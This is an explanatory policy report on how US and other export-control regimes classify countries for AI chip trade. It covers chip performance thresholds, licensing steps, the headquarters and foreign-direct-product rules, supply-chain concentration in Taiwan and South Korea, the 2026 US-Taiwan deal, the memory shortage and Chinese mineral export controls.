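# Trusted supply chains for AI hardware: how countries are classified and what the classification gives them

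## What it means to classify a country as a trusted partner

In AI hardware trade, a trusted partner is a country that a government treats as safe to supply or to buy from. The term has no fixed legal meaning. Governments keep different lists for different purposes, and a country's place on them affects whether its companies can import the most powerful processors freely, only with a permit, or not at all. The American lists matter most because US export law applies to advanced chips, including those made in other countries.

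An AI chip is a processor built for the enormous number of multiplications needed to train or run a large model. Nvidia lists the main version of its H100, for example, with 80 gigabytes of memory, which the processor can read at 3.35 terabytes per second, and a power draw of up to 700 watts. Memory that fast is a specialised product called high-bandwidth memory, which US law controls under a separate entry. Manufacturers mount four or eight H100s in a server, and a data centre links many servers so that thousands of chips can work on one model.

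Countries want different things from the AI supply chain. Some want their companies to buy chips and own the data centres. Others would accept remote access, which means renting computing power over a network from a data centre that may be abroad. A bank or ministry may only want to use frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, which requires no hardware at home. A country with factories, minerals or engineers may mainly want others to choose it as a supplier. One classification rarely covers all of these aims. Permission to import chips does not oblige an American company to offer its newest model, and membership in a supplier coalition does not include permission to buy chips.

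### Whom to sell to and whom to buy from

A government deciding whom to sell to worries that the customer might use the chips to train models for a hostile army, resell them, or let somebody else use them over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, cited military use as its concern in its 2023 chip rules, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. It wanted to restrict China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its armed forces.

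A government deciding whom to buy from worries that the supplier might tamper with equipment, spy through it, or stop deliveries during a dispute. In the best-known case, several governments have shut the Chinese manufacturer Huawei out of their mobile networks. Governments control sales through export licences, whereas they use purchasing bans, subsidies and long-term contracts to steer what their countries buy.

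A country can be a useful supplier but a risky customer, for example if it has excellent chip-packaging plants but weak customs checks. A country with no chip industry may still be a safe customer.

Sellers have their own reasons to want a long list of acceptable customers. In 2025, President Trump signed an order that makes foreign sales of American AI technology a policy goal (reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, 2025). That goal conflicts with export controls whenever officials decide how far to trust a buyer.

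### Why governments sort whole countries

A government would need a great many people to judge every sale on its merits, regardless of the country involved. When BIS tightened its rules for chip factories in January 2025, it expected that change alone to add 375 licence applications a year (*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). For each one, staff have to check the buyer, its owners and its plans. The bureau's capacity is limited. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a Commerce Department that emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry, and *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* (Washington Trade & Tariff Letter) reports that members of both parties objected to proposed cuts to the bureau's budget.

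Slow licence reviews can send orders to foreign suppliers. Imran Khalid, in *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), reports a survey by the US-China Business Council of member firms facing long waits for licences to sell in China. Of these firms, 82 percent said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. The council's members have an interest in faster licensing, and the survey was not confined to AI chips. Still, if every sale to a close ally went through the same review, the queue would grow for everybody, and a country list keeps most harmless sales out of it with little administrative work.

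The risk of resale is another reason to classify by country. Chips are small and valuable, and even an honest first buyer can't guarantee that they won't be diverted, meaning that the chips, or the use of them, pass to someone who isn't allowed to have them. What happens after delivery depends partly on the customs officers, company registers and courts of the country that receives the chips, whoever the buyer is.

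A company can promise to keep its own chips, but only a state can police its borders, prosecute smugglers or adopt matching controls. A list of trusted countries gives states a reason to do these things. BIS uses this incentive explicitly in its November 2026 rule on remote access, where it warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

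For years before the AI boom, US rules sorted countries into "Computer Tiers" for exports of powerful computers. BIS (2006), for example, moved Bulgaria from Tier 3 to Tier 1.

Sorting by country ignores what an official might have known about the customer. A hospital in a doubtful country has to wait for a licence, while a shell company in a favoured one can get chips until it is detected. If a list considers only the destination, a company from an embargoed country can evade it by opening a subsidiary in a trusted one. A low ranking is also a public judgement on a government that may think of itself as a friend. US partners and allies, as well as industry, protested before the May 2025 decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a three-tier scheme for the whole world, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

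### How the rules measure a chip

Before the destination matters, the chip has to be powerful enough for the rules to cover it. The US measure is total processing performance, or TPP. BIS defines it in the control list as

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

and adds up the result over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. One such computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). Data sheets by convention count it as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula, so that 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure a manufacturer already prints. The bit length is the size of the numbers going into the multiplication. Multiplying by it puts chips that do many coarse calculations on the same scale as chips that do fewer precise ones.

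Nvidia's headline figure for the H100, 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, cannot be used directly because it assumes sparsity, a technique that exploits a regular pattern of zeros in a neural network. The legal definition counts only "dense" calculation, which does not use this technique. A footnote to an early data sheet from Nvidia (2024) gives the figures without sparsity as half of those shown. Halving 3,958 gives 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 comes to 15,832.

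| H100 operation | Dense rate (trillions per second) | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| 16-bit | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| 64-bit | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |

If a chip's total processing performance (TPP) differs between bit lengths, the highest figure counts. The main threshold for the most strictly controlled category of chips is 4,800. The H100 would fall below this on its 64-bit work alone, but its 8-bit work puts it at about 3.3 times the threshold. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls into the category if its performance density, the TPP divided by the area of silicon in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. This second test stops a buyer from assembling the same computing power out of smaller chips that each stay below 4,800.

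### One export decision, step by step

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern goods with both civilian and military uses. According to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, an exporter's obligations depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. Suppose an American distributor has an order for 1,000 H100s from a data-centre company in Malaysia.

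1. **Item.** The distributor looks for the chip on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code. With a TPP above 4,800 the H100 belongs under 3A090.a. The exporter makes this classification and answers for mistakes, though it can ask BIS to decide.
2. **Destination.** For most goods the exporter consults a table of countries and reasons for control, in which an X means that a licence requirement applies: the export needs government permission first. For AI chips the regulations name the destinations directly. They include several of the standing Country Groups and, since November 2026, Malaysia and four other countries that BIS considers prone to diversion. Had the order come from Japan, the destination alone would not have triggered a requirement.
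3. **End user.** The distributor checks the buyer against the government's lists of people and companies barred from receiving US goods. It also has to find out who owns the buyer.
4. **End use.** Some purposes, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, require a licence or rule out the sale whatever the country. Renting out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies joined the purposes that need a licence in November 2026. Help with a weapons project through finance or freight, the last fact on BIS's list, can also make a customer off limits.
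5. **Exception.** If a licence requirement applies, the distributor looks for a licence exception, a standing permission that lets qualifying exports go ahead without an individual application. Each has its own conditions. As a rule, exceptions do not rescue a sale to a barred person or for a barred purpose.
6. **Application.** With no exception available, the distributor applies to BIS. The August 2026 text of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes trade rules, requires a purchase order and the total TPP of the shipment, here about 15.8 million. BIS generally licenses no more chips than the purchase order covers. It can grant the licence, refuse it, or attach conditions.

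A favourable country classification matters mostly at the second step, where it removes one reason for needing a licence. The third and fourth steps still apply, so a buyer in the most trusted country can need a licence because of who it is or what it plans to do.

### The headquarters test

BIS has a separate rule for ownership because companies can buy chips through subsidiaries in other countries. Its headquarters test classifies a company by where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered, regardless of where the chips are. If the headquarters is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country (one under a US arms embargo, such as China), supplying the company with advanced AI chips requires a licence, even if they are delivered to a third country. BIS gives the example of a cloud provider headquartered in China with servers in another country.

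The test took effect on 17 November 2023. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement to another part of the regulations, and four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the new scheme. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), this left exporters unsure whether the older test still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did. Exporters therefore have to trace a customer's ownership up to the ultimate parent, which is harder than checking a delivery address.

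An independent data centre in a third country can still pass the test, buy the chips, and rent them to a Chinese company over the network. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule, presents its limits on such rentals as a logical extension of the controls on Chinese-owned buyers. A customer can also benefit from having an American parent. In Malaysia and the four other countries, the new licence requirement does not cover chips for such companies, provided the exporter meets reporting conditions. So two neighbouring data centres in Kuala Lumpur, one American-owned and one Malaysian-owned, can face different rules for the same chip.

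### How US law reaches goods made abroad

Countries can't easily avoid these restrictions by buying chips made outside the United States, because US law covers many of those sales too. American goods stay subject to the EAR after they leave the country, so a firm in Singapore that resells a US-origin server must work through the same questions as the original exporter. A foreign-made product is also subject to the EAR if its controlled American content exceeds a set share, known as the de minimis level.

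The foreign direct product rule goes further because it can cover products that contain no American parts. It applies to certain foreign goods made directly with US technology or software, and to goods from a plant whose essential equipment was made that way. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) counts even testing equipment as essential if production depends on it. A Taiwanese factory that makes a chip for a European designer can therefore need US permission to ship it to Malaysia, because of the software used to design the chip or the machines used to make it.

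At the end of 2024, the version of this rule for AI chips covered goods bound for certain Country Groups, or for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. It now covers all destinations, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this worldwide scope in November 2026 while removing most of the Diffusion Rule. A foreign-made chip bound for Japan may be subject to the EAR and still not need a licence. But the US government decides which destinations get that treatment, and the government of the country where the chip is made cannot waive a US requirement.

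### Different words and different lists

On 29 September 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The "advanced SI semiconductors" in the November 2026 rule are AI chips. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, points out that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The new term is easy to misread because developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Some agencies still write "AI", as Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

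The lists of countries are harder to reconcile than the terminology. US export law has standing Country Groups, to which the Diffusion Rule briefly added three tiers. The November 2026 rule added a list of diversion-risk countries. The US government also approves individual companies and data centres, leads the Pax Silica coalition on AI supply chains, and has intervened in who may use certain frontier models. Japan, the European Union, India and China classify customers and suppliers by their own criteria.

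A country can be favoured on one of these lists and disfavoured on another. Singapore, for example, took part in the launch of Pax Silica in December 2025, and eleven months later BIS put it on the list of countries with a higher than normal risk of diversion. Even within the EAR, some countries belong to both a restricted group and a favoured group, so the chip rules include a clause that determines which one prevails.

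## Where AI hardware is made and how concentrated production is

An AI server is the product of at least half a dozen countries, and at several steps no more than three firms can do the work. This concentration gives export permissions their force. If the United States refuses a data centre Nvidia's chips, the data centre can't simply order equivalents from another country. The United States also can't fill its own data centres without factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

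### From raw material to rack

Chipmaking begins with very pure silicon. Manufacturers melt it, pull a single crystal from the melt and saw the crystal into wafers, thin discs that each hold dozens of large chips. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, supply about half the world's wafers. Japanese firms also lead in photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits on a wafer. Mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply most of the ultra-pure quartz for the crucibles that hold the molten silicon, which gives the United States a near-monopoly. Factories also use helium, neon and other gases. Servers and factory equipment need minor metals that come mostly from Chinese refineries: gallium for power converters and lasers, germanium for optical fibre, and rare earths for the magnets in motors and pumps.

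A lithography machine projects each layer of the circuit pattern onto the coated wafer. For the finest layers, chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells EUV machines, and it depends on the German firm Zeiss for their mirrors. Older machines from ASML, Nikon or Canon are good enough for the coarser layers. Most of the other tools, which deposit, etch and inspect material, come from American and Japanese companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron.

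Nvidia, AMD, Google and Broadcom design the leading AI chips in the United States, and other companies manufacture them. A modern processor has tens of billions of transistors, so engineers need specialised software to lay one out. Three suppliers dominate the market for this software: Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, which began as an American business and now has a German owner. The US controls foreign-made chips partly through this software.

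A foundry makes chips to other firms' designs, in factories called fabs. TSMC of Taiwan earned a record 72.5 percent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and China's SMIC 5.4 percent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares understate how much the AI industry relies on TSMC because they cover every kind of contract chip, including cheap ones for cars and televisions. TSMC makes the main AI chips of Nvidia, AMD and Google.

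The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of ordinary memory dies. Only three companies make it in quantity. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* estimates their revenue shares in the second quarter of 2026 at 50 percent for SK hynix (South Korea), 33 percent for Samsung (South Korea) and 18 percent for Micron (United States). These shares change quickly. SK hynix had 58 percent a quarter earlier, and the investment bank Bernstein thinks Samsung overtook it in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue against $7.6 billion. Bernstein based these figures on regional export statistics (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*), so they are rougher than figures from company accounts.

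In advanced packaging, a factory mounts processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring, so data can move between them quickly. TSMC also does most of this work for AI chips. Other packaging firms include ASE of Taiwan, with its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor of the United States. Assemblers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then build the packaged chips into servers. These three are Taiwanese but have plants in several countries, and customers can change assemblers far more easily than they can change foundries.

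| Step | Leading firms | Home countries | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor metals | Chinese refiners | China | Nearly all primary gallium; about nine-tenths of refined rare earths |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco | Japan | About half between them |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | Only supplier |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | US, Germany | Three firms dominate |
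| AI chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Broadcom | US | Nvidia is the largest |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC | Taiwan | 72.5% in Q2 2026 (Focus Taiwan) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, US | 50%, 33% and 18% in Q2 2026 (EconoTimes) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Taiwan, US | TSMC does most AI work |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan | Several competitors |

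### Measuring concentration

Economists commonly measure market concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, while ten equal suppliers score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

For contract chipmaking, the five largest firms are TSMC, Samsung, SMIC, UMC of Taiwan (3.9 percent) and GlobalFoundries of the United States (3.2 percent). The last two shares come from the same TrendForce data in 金融界's *2026年第二季全球前十大晶圆代工产值环比增长11.5%再创新高* (2026). By firm, the calculation is

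**72.5² + 5.9² + 5.4² + 3.9² + 3.2² = 5,345.7**

The smaller foundries together have 9.1 percent of the market and none has more than 3.2 percent, so they can add at most about 28 points to the index. That puts the index at around 5,350, of which TSMC accounts for 5,256.

High-bandwidth memory looks healthier by firm, since there are three suppliers of some size. The published shares add up to 101 because of rounding. After scaling them back to 100, the index comes to about 3,840. But two of the three suppliers are in South Korea, and a war or an export ban there would affect both. By country, the same market has only two shares, 83 percent for South Korea and 18 percent for the United States, or 82.2 and 17.8 after scaling:

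**82.2² + 17.8² ≈ 7,070**

| Market, Q2 2026 | Index by firm | Index by home country |
|---|---|---|
| Contract chipmaking | about 5,350 | at least 5,900 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 3,840 | about 7,070 |

Memory is therefore the more concentrated of the two by country. This remained true after Samsung's gains in the spring of 2026, which narrowed the gap between the two Korean firms while South Korea's share rose from 79 to 83 percent.

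The index assigns each company to the country where it is headquartered, but its factories may be elsewhere. Micron, for example, is American but has large memory plants in Taiwan and Japan. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of output, because TSMC charges more per wafer than its rivals. Nor does the index measure how long it would take to replace a supplier. A customer might replace a server assembler within months, but nobody could replace ASML within a decade at any price now offered.

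### How much a second supplier helps

Suppose that a server depends on five steps (lithography, fabrication, memory, packaging and assembly), each with a single supplier, and that each supplier has a 2 percent chance of a serious disruption in any year. The 2 percent is only for illustration. If the disruptions are independent of each other, the chance that all five steps work all year is

**0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904, or 90.4 percent**

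So five fairly reliable suppliers in a row give a chain that fails about once a decade. Now add a second supplier at one step, able to take over the whole volume. That step fails only if both suppliers do, with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and the chain works with probability

**0.98⁴ × 0.9996 ≈ 0.922, or 92.2 percent**

The gain is less than two percentage points because the other four steps are as likely to fail as before. Backups at all five steps would raise the figure to 99.8 percent, but would require duplicating some of the world's most expensive factories and a lithography company that has no competitor.

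The calculation also assumes that suppliers fail independently, which is not true when they share a location. Suppose half of each supplier's risk comes from an event that would stop both, such as an earthquake in the district where both have their plants. The second supplier then raises the chain's chances only to 91.3 percent, half the improvement it would bring if the risks were independent.

A blockade of Taiwan or a war over it would break the assumption more thoroughly, because it could stop fabrication, packaging, and part of memory production and server assembly all at once. Such overlap makes a year with some disruption less likely than the formula suggests, but it would make the disruption much worse. A company can get through a few months without one assembler by drawing on stocks. It can't do much if TSMC's Taiwanese fabs stop, because all their customers would turn to the same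 substitutes at once. The arithmetic explains why governments pay for factories elsewhere, whether or not they should accept this dependence on a partner they trust.

### How far production has moved

The US share of the world's wafer fabrication fell from 37 percent in 1990 to less than 10 percent in 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*. TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, is the main attempt to reverse this decline for advanced chips. TSMC says it plans to invest $265 billion there, including $100 billion that the US government announced in July 2026. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that President Trump gave the total as $365 billion at a ceremony in December and that TSMC corrected the figure.

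Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing technology after a length in nanometres, though the name no longer matches any one measurement on the chip. A lower number means a newer process. The timetable below follows GeekRadar's account, with equipment dates from *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) and the fourth fab's processes from Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*.

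| Arizona fab | Process | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N4 (4 nm class) | High-volume production since late 2024 |
| 2 | N3 (3 nm) | Building complete in 2025; equipment from late 2026; volume production planned for the second half of 2027 |
| 3 | N2 (2 nm) and A16 | Equipment from September 2027; volume production planned by the end of the decade |
| 4 | N2 and A16 | Site preparation under way in July 2026 |
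| 5 | No process announced for this building | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026; no production date |

The working fab is a success. TSMC says its yield, the proportion of usable chips, is comparable to that of its Taiwanese fabs, which answers an early doubt about whether the company could repeat its results abroad. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026, which is less impressive than it sounds because one phone or watch can contain several chips and Apple hasn't said what proportion of its supply comes from Phoenix.

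Arizona is still behind Taiwan, however, and will remain so for some years under current plans. TSMC's 2 nm process began to earn revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and Tom's Hardware lists a fab in Hsinchu, Taiwan, that is already increasing production. Arizona will get the same process perhaps three or four years later. TSMC is also adding 3 nm capacity in Tainan, Taiwan, with volume production due in the first half of 2027, according to TrendForce (2026). That is earlier than at the Arizona 3 nm fab, whose shell has been standing since 2025. Starting production in a finished building takes a long time because TSMC has to install the equipment, get the line to work consistently, and let each customer test its designs on it.

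About 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and beyond will be in Arizona once all the announced fabs there are complete, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. That would be a large change from today, but most of the rest would still be in Taiwan.

Packaging has moved less than fabrication. In July 2026 TSMC produced some of the first Nvidia GB300 processors made in Arizona, but had to fly them to Taiwan for packaging (Saleem, 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*). Until American plants can package these chips, a crisis in Taiwan would stop their production even though the silicon is made in Phoenix. TSMC started early construction of its own Arizona packaging plant in 2026. In June it also signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor to expand packaging and testing in the United States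 (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S*). Server assembly is easier to move. In 2025 Nvidia announced plants with Foxconn in Houston and with Wistron in Dallas, and expected both to increase mass production within 12 to 15 months, according to TechPowerUp.

TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto, Japan, uses what the company calls specialty technology to make chips for products such as image sensors and car electronics. It helps Japanese manufacturers that ran out of such chips during the pandemic, but it cannot replace the Taiwanese fabs that make AI processors.

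### The US-Taiwan deal of 2026

The United States has used tariffs to speed up this move. Under a memorandum of 15 January 2026, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American production of chips, energy and AI, and Taiwan's government is to provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees for further investment. In exchange, the United States promised to cap its general "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 percent, down from 20 percent (Yee, 2026, *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle*).

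For AI hardware, the more important terms concern Section 232, a law that lets the president tax imports on grounds of national security. A Taiwanese company building a fab in the United States may import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity free of any Section 232 chip duties during the approved construction period. After the fab opens, the allowance drops to 1.5 times its capacity. The owner of a fab designed for 20,000 wafers a month could therefore import the equivalent of 50,000 wafers a month duty-free during construction and 30,000 afterwards. The fab would by then supply 20,000 itself, so the company's duty-free sales in America could stay at 50,000 a month. The company thus benefits from building in the United States and can keep shipping from Taiwan, but only if the fab reaches its planned output on time.

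The benefit depends on broad US chip duties that Washington had still not issued in June 2026. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, wanted the quotas and exemptions settled first. CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026) reports that, until they were settled, Cheng hoped the duties would come as late as possible.

A wider Agreement on Reciprocal Trade followed in February. Taiwan agreed to cut or remove 99 percent of its tariff barriers and planned to buy $44.4 billion of American liquefied natural gas and crude oil between 2025 and 2029, along with aircraft and power equipment. USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* notes that Taiwan had to submit the agreement to its legislature for review. It also confirms preferential treatment in the Section 232 chip investigation and links this to Taiwan's "economic and national security alignment", so the tariff discount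 depends partly on Taiwan's standing as a trusted partner.

The 15 percent ceiling hasn't ended the bargaining over rates. In July 2026 the United States set a 10 percent tariff on Taiwanese goods after an investigation into forced labour, and in November the US Trade Representative proposed 15 percent in a separate case about excess industrial capacity. Japan, South Korea and the European Union would face the same rate, so Taiwan would lose its advantage over them. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, still said businesses were relieved, because they had feared the two tariffs would be added together (黃 (2026), in *台灣關稅恐從10%升至15%、對日韓優勢將消失？*). The proposal, due for a hearing in January 2027, would exempt semiconductors, computers and servers but keeps open an alternative with rates of up to 25 percent (三立新聞網's *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記*).

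Taiwan's exports of electronics to the United States reached $180.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 72.5 percent more than a year earlier, while other industrial exports rose by only 5.7 percent. Higher prices may explain part of the increase, but demand for AI servers has grown faster than the new factories, and the Arizona fabs do not appear to have reduced American dependence on Taiwan so far.

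### The memory shortage of 2026

In 2026 memory ran short even though the leading makers are all in South Korea and the United States, and no government had cut off their customers. The shortage extends beyond HBM to DRAM in general, the working memory in every server, computer and phone. DRAM revenue rose 24.5 percent in the third quarter, to $192.6 billion, according to TrendForce figures reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026).

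| Maker | DRAM revenue, Q3 2026 | Change from Q2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $72.8 billion | +19.4% | 37.8% |
| SK hynix | $55.3 billion | +43.4% | 28.7% |
| Micron | $39.8 billion | +10.4% | 20.6% |

Profits and prices suggest that memory revenue is rising because of scarcity, not just because companies are selling more. SK hynix kept 80 percent of its revenue as operating profit for the quarter, and its revenue was 328 percent higher than a year earlier (Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*). TrendForce expected contract prices for conventional DRAM to rise by another 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter.

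The pressure came from American cloud companies, which negotiated supply agreements lasting several years and then ordered even more server memory. The three big makers had also shifted production towards their most advanced products, which left too little of the older kinds. Nanya, a much smaller Taiwanese maker, helped fill that shortage, and its DRAM revenue rose 59.9 percent in the quarter. If Bernstein's estimates are right, the two Korean companies earned about $16 billion from HBM in the third quarter, less than a tenth of all DRAM revenue.

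According to TrendForce, SK hynix had trouble with the timing of data signals in HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, and customers took longer to approve the product. The company postponed full production to the third quarter and switched some capacity to ordinary memory. A second supplier helps in a shortage only if the customer has already tested and approved its product. It is therefore optimistic to assume, as in the probability calculation above, that a backup takes over at once and at full volume.

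Who bears the memory shortage depends on long-term contracts. SK hynix has them with 14 major customers, and price ceilings in such agreements cover about half of all DRAM purchases. Phone and computer makers are already struggling to absorb price increases, which is one reason TrendForce expected prices to rise more slowly. Small buyers have the least protection. A university in Japan or a start-up in Germany may not need an export licence for its servers but still find that larger customers have reserved the memory.

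### Chinese minerals and export restrictions

China is strongest at the start of the supply chain. It produces nearly all the world's primary gallium, more than half of its refined germanium and about nine-tenths of its refined rare earths. This lead comes more from its refining industry than from its mineral deposits. Gallium is a by-product of making alumina for aluminium, and germanium comes mostly from zinc processing and coal ash. Other countries have the raw materials but let their refineries close or never built them, because Chinese producers were cheaper. Some are trying to build new ones, partly through Pax Silica, but a refinery takes years to build and needs a buyer willing to pay more than the Chinese price.

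China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023. At the end of 2024, it tightened controls on exports to the United States with Announcement No. 46. The announcement bans exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users or for military purposes. It also bans, in principle, all exports to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and requires stricter checks on graphite.

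China suspended the wider ban for a year in November 2025. On 24 November 2026, the Ministry of Commerce extended the suspension to cover 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027 (Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026)). The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) incorrectly describes it as running "through 2027". The ban on military users and uses remains in force (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)). American civilian buyers can get these metals again, though under the older licensing system.

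The extension came a week after a summit between Trump and Xi. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told Global Times that it showed goodwill and flexibility. Analysts in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) point out that its length roughly matches the current US-China trade truce. Both readings can be true. An American manufacturer has legal access for two months at a time and can use it to build up stocks, which is practical for gallium because the industry needs little of it, but it can't safely plan a factory around Chinese supply.

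Rare earths come under separate rules, which the November extension does not affect. In April 2025 China introduced licences for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when hot. It announced broader controls in October 2025 and suspended them for a year the following month. Like the American foreign direct product rule, the broader controls would have covered some goods made abroad, in this case those containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths.

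## The standing country lists in US export law

The Country Groups are lettered lists in a supplement to Part 740 of the EAR. The supplement dates from 1996, a quarter of a century before the first controls on AI chips, and US officials designed it mainly to slow the spread of weapons. In October 2023 BIS used the same lists to decide which export destinations require a licence for AI chips, and most of that decision still applies.

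### Which groups matter for chips

Group A lists partners, Group B lists many ordinary trading partners, Group C is empty, and Group D lists countries that raise some concern. Most of the lettered groups have numbered columns, and a country can have a mark in several of them. The table follows BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, which includes a change made in July 2026.

| Group | Basis | Some members |
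|---|---|---|
| A:1 | Membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement | Japan, Germany, South Korea, India |
| A:5 | US decision; the closest partners | Japan, Germany, South Korea, India, United Arab Emirates |
| A:6 | US decision; partners with somewhat fewer privileges | Israel, Singapore, Taiwan |
| D:1 | National security concern | China, Russia, Vietnam, Cambodia |
| D:4 | Missile concern | China, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Qatar |
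| D:5 | US arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran, Venezuela |
| E | Support for terrorism, or a unilateral US embargo | Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria |

All four countries in Group E are also in D:5, so Group E adds little to the chip rules. Macau is in D:1 and D:4 but not D:5, which is why the rules repeatedly list it separately.

### How a country gets onto a list

Columns A:1 to A:4 follow four international regimes, in which governments agree on lists of sensitive goods and control them under their own laws. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, and the other three cover missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear supplies. Until 2015, A:1 listed the members of CoCom, the committee that coordinated Western export controls during the Cold War. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015)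 replaced them with Wassenaar members.

Membership in an export control regime doesn't guarantee a country a place in the corresponding US column. The United States leaves Russia, Ukraine and Malta out of A:1 although all three belong to Wassenaar, and it leaves China, Russia and Belarus out of the column for the Nuclear Suppliers Group although they belong to that group.

BIS has published no formula for placing countries in A:5 or A:6. Most countries in A:5 belong to all four regimes, but Singapore and Taiwan belong to none and are still in A:6. The United Arab Emirates also belongs to none, and BIS moved it from D:3 and D:4 straight to A:5 in July 2026. BIS gave its reasons in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It praised the country's system for controlling sensitive trade and noted that a US export control officer works there. It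 also cited military cooperation against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. The trade controls are relevant to whether goods will be diverted, but BIS did not explain how the investment is.

D:5 is the most mechanical of the lists because it copies the State Department's arms embargoes. If the two differ, the State Department's list prevails. BIS removed Cambodia from D:5 in February 2026 (BIS 2026), about three months after the White House announced the end of the arms embargo on the country. Cambodia is still in D:1, so AI chips sent there still need a licence, but Cambodia and its companies no longer face the harsher treatment given to embargoed countries.

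### India's promotion in 2018

India moved from A:6 to A:1 and A:5 on 3 August 2018, becoming the 37th country in A:5. BIS gave two main reasons. The United States had recognised India as a Major Defense Partner in June 2016, and India had since joined three of the four regimes. It joined the missile regime in June 2016, Wassenaar in December 2017 and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons, in January 2018. India was still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where decisions need consensus and China opposed its entry. BIS described the change as one of a series of reforms that the two governments had agreed on.

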